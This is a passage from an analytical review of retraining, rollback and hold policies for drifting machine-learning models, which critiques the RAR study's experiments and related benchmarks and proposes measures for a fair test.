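RAR's largest wins at 1,000 partly reflect a weakness in the cost-aware policy. On the two forest streams, that policy almost stopped retraining, and its accuracy fell to 42.5% and 25.4%. Alarms are frequent there, so H is probably close to its minimum. With H at 2,700, even a 30-point loss has an estimated cost of only 810, which is below 1,000, so the policy doesn't retrain. Its estimate counts a new model's benefit only until the next alarm, though the benefit may last much longer. A better forecast of that benefit, like Regol and colleagues', might have closed much of the gap.

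One pass through a stream is weak evidence for one rule over another, because a small change in timing can alter the rest of the run. On the airline data, the cost-aware policy and detector-triggered retraining had the same first 27 retrainings. The cost-aware policy then delayed the next one by 210 cases. After that, it received 38 alarms, compared with 15 for detector-triggered retraining, and retrained 23 more times.

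### Corrupted data

Sadeghian and colleagues expected rollback to be most useful when faulty inputs set off an alarm and the system retrained on them. They tested this on airline data corrupted in two ways. The obvious corruption replaced values at random, and RAR's data-quality filter caught 99.9% of the affected cases. The subtle corruption, designed to get past the filter, changed the units in part of the data and deleted some values. The filter caught only 0.5% of those cases.

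| Rival | RAR's lead, obvious corruption | RAR's lead, subtle corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 549 (no clear difference) | 9,777 |
| Periodic retraining | −21,172 | −23,361 |
| Detector-triggered retraining | −22,796 | −25,819 |
| Canary only | −14,162 | −18,055 |

These figures are for ρ = 1. After the subtle corruption began, RAR rolled back a model for poor performance in 22 of the 30 runs, but it still did worse than every policy that retrained more freely.

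Part of the reason is that RAR retrains as soon as 70% of the training window has labels. On the stream with obvious corruption, its new models trained on between 1,890 and 2,289 cases, while its rivals' models trained on 2,700. The learner also mattered. With naive Bayes, a simpler method, RAR's accuracy on that stream was 58.3% instead of 54.3%, a difference nearly as large as the gap between RAR and detector-triggered retraining.

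The design of the test probably favoured retraining as well. The corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so a model trained on the changed units could learn to predict correctly from them. In practice, engineers would eventually repair the feed, and that model would then make errors on the correct data. A fairer test of rollback would repair the feed partway through and count the errors that follow. Only one stream had temporary corruption, and it drifted afterwards. On that stream, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining by only 207 units, and with naive Bayes it lost by 4,050.

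### Holds that depend on the cause

A hold can keep a controller from responding to a new shift. Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR's two kinds of hold with a single 5,000-case hold after any rollback. They used the stream with corruption followed by drift, and expected the single hold to still be in force when the drift arrived.

The hold ended too early to matter in all 30 runs because an unrelated rollback had started it about 4,000 cases before the corruption. The two versions finished with almost the same utility.

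The researchers then built another stream to create the situation they had in mind, with 2,266 corrupted cases, 500 clean ones and then the drift. The single hold was now in force in every run when the drift arrived, while RAR's hold had ended 146 cases earlier. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the single hold. This shows that a hold tied to the cause can help, but the size of the benefit depends on the timing the researchers chose. If the drift had come 200 cases earlier, both versions would have been on hold.

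Neither experiment included a version without any hold, so they can't show how many repeated failures a hold prevents. Another test of retraining policies offers some evidence that waiting can help. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) limited each policy to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy retrained whenever recent errors passed a threshold. When retraining was quick, it used all its retrainings on random noise before an abrupt shift. When each retraining took 520 cases and blocked any other in the meantime, the delay acted as a hold. The policy had about four retrainings left when the shift came, and its accuracy afterwards was 72%, compared with 49% when retraining was quick.

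### Whether simple schedules win elsewhere

Dasari ran 3,933 experiments, using a linear classifier instead of a tree. The results favoured periodic retraining, as in RAR's test. On artificial data with an abrupt shift, accuracy after the shift was 9.0 percentage points higher with a fixed schedule than with retraining triggered by a drift detector. With gradual drift, the difference was 16.0 points. The detector compared recent errors with earlier ones and often missed a slow rise. With recurring drift, the triggered policies did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

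The experiment's design somewhat favored the fixed schedule. The schedule spread its budget evenly and the shift came halfway through the stream, so about half the budget was always left for the new conditions. In practice, an operator does not know when the next shift will come or how many more there will be.

Whether the model also made a small update after every labelled case mattered more than the choice of policy. With these updates, no policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. On LendingClub loans, accuracy after the shift was 71.5% with small updates and no retraining, compared with 70.4% for a periodically retrained model without them. But labels arrived immediately in these experiments, while a real lender would have to make each small update a year late.

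Other comparisons are less favourable to fixed schedules. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) studied models that forecast demand for computing capacity. Retraining at drift alarms halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule and gave more accurate forecasts for half of the data series. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), some detectors were so sensitive that acting on their alarms used more energy than periodic retraining, but on each of the three datasets, at least one version with a detector saved energy without losing accuracy. A fixed schedule is therefore a strong baseline, but it does not always perform best.

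### How much the RAR results can show

Twelve of the 13 streams come from just five datasets, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent streams would. The 30 seeds change only which cases go to the canary, so every policy without a canary gave identical results in all 30 runs. A difference that holds across seeds may therefore not hold for new data.

The canary's random choices can also have large effects. On the electricity data, RAR's utility formed three separate clusters, depending on which borderline models were promoted. Changing RAR's settings also had uneven effects. Sending 10% of cases to the canary instead of 20% raised utility by 12,384 on one stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another. An operator can't rely on the default settings without testing them on its own data.

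Nearly all the results depend on one learner. Sadeghian and colleagues repeated four of the policies with naive Bayes on five streams, and the ranking of RAR and detector-triggered retraining reversed on one stream at a ρ of 1. The learner can also change how well a detector scores. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, scored three detectors on one stream by delays, false alarms and missed shifts. One of them, DDM, ranked first when it monitored a naive Bayes model and last with a Hoeffding tree.

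Alerts also cannot help in this test, because nobody in the simulation acts on them. The alerts-only policy makes exactly the same predictions as no response but is charged extra for the alerts. In a real company, an alert might lead an engineer to repair a feed. The researchers planned to test RAR without alerts but did not, because their software could not cleanly remove them.

None of the study's six hypotheses held in full. The researchers say they wrote them before the main runs, but they have no dated record of this. They deserve credit for reporting the failures, some of which reflect flaws in the tests more than in the policy. For example, the study did not test its question about the harm from bad updates, and its first test of holds never created the situation it was meant to study.

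Average utility is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Across all the streams, RAR created about 195 new models in each run. If one update in a thousand were disastrous, 195 independent updates would have only about an 18% chance of including one. The researchers also reported the worst of the 30 runs, but all the runs used the same data and differed only in the canary's random choices. Their utility also treats every wrong prediction as equally bad, so a missed fraud of $10,000 counts the same as a needless check on a $10 purchase.

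### What a fair test should measure

A test of a response policy should report at least five results, because a policy can do well on one and fail badly on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Total cost | Losses from errors, plus retraining, labels, reviews, approvals and rollbacks |
| Time in an unsafe state | Number of cases or days with the error rate above a set limit |
| Recovery time | Time from first crossing the limit until the error rate stays below it |
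| Worst-group harm | Highest error rate in any group, and how long it lasts |
| Needless actions | Actions taken when no harmful shift is present |

Costs differ widely between organisations, so a test should report the total cost over a range of prices. The RAR study does this well for retraining, but labels are free in its calculations. For a policy that can hand off cases, the total must also include the cost of reviewers and their mistakes.

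Average accuracy can conceal a long period of failure. In the second test of holds, RAR was clearly more accurate than the version with a single hold, yet for 29% of the stream it did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. The single-hold version did worse than that rule for 36% of the stream, and neither result would be acceptable for most uses.

Lamaakal and colleagues measure recovery time from the start of the shift. If the shift is gradual, the error rate is still below the limit at that point, so by their definition the system counts as recovered immediately. The definition also ignores a second failure soon after the first recovery. A test can avoid both problems by measuring from when the error rate first crosses the limit and counting the system as recovered only if the error rate then stays below the limit for a set period.

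Results for separate groups can reveal harm that an overall figure misses. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, found shifts within groups that did not show up in performance on the whole dataset. A response can also help the average patient without closing the gap between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed clinical models for hospital readmission, death and pneumonia, whose accuracy for women and men diverged over time. Updating the models returned the gap nearly to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect for pneumonia. The RAR study did not report results by group.

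To count needless actions, a test needs some streams without harmful shifts. On the poker data, which served this purpose, RAR never retrained and sent only two alerts per run, while periodic retraining updated the model 379 times without improving its accuracy. The test also needs a rule for repeated alarms. Iovine and colleagues separate repeated alarms about a known shift from false alarms. This is reasonable for a detector, but if a policy retrains at each of five alarms about the same shift, the last four retrainings may be needless even though every alarm was correct.

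The other streams must contain shifts that make the model perform worse, and researchers should check this before comparing policies. Dasari found three of five real datasets unsuitable. In one of the three, which contained card transactions, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. On such data, a policy of doing nothing will usually look best.
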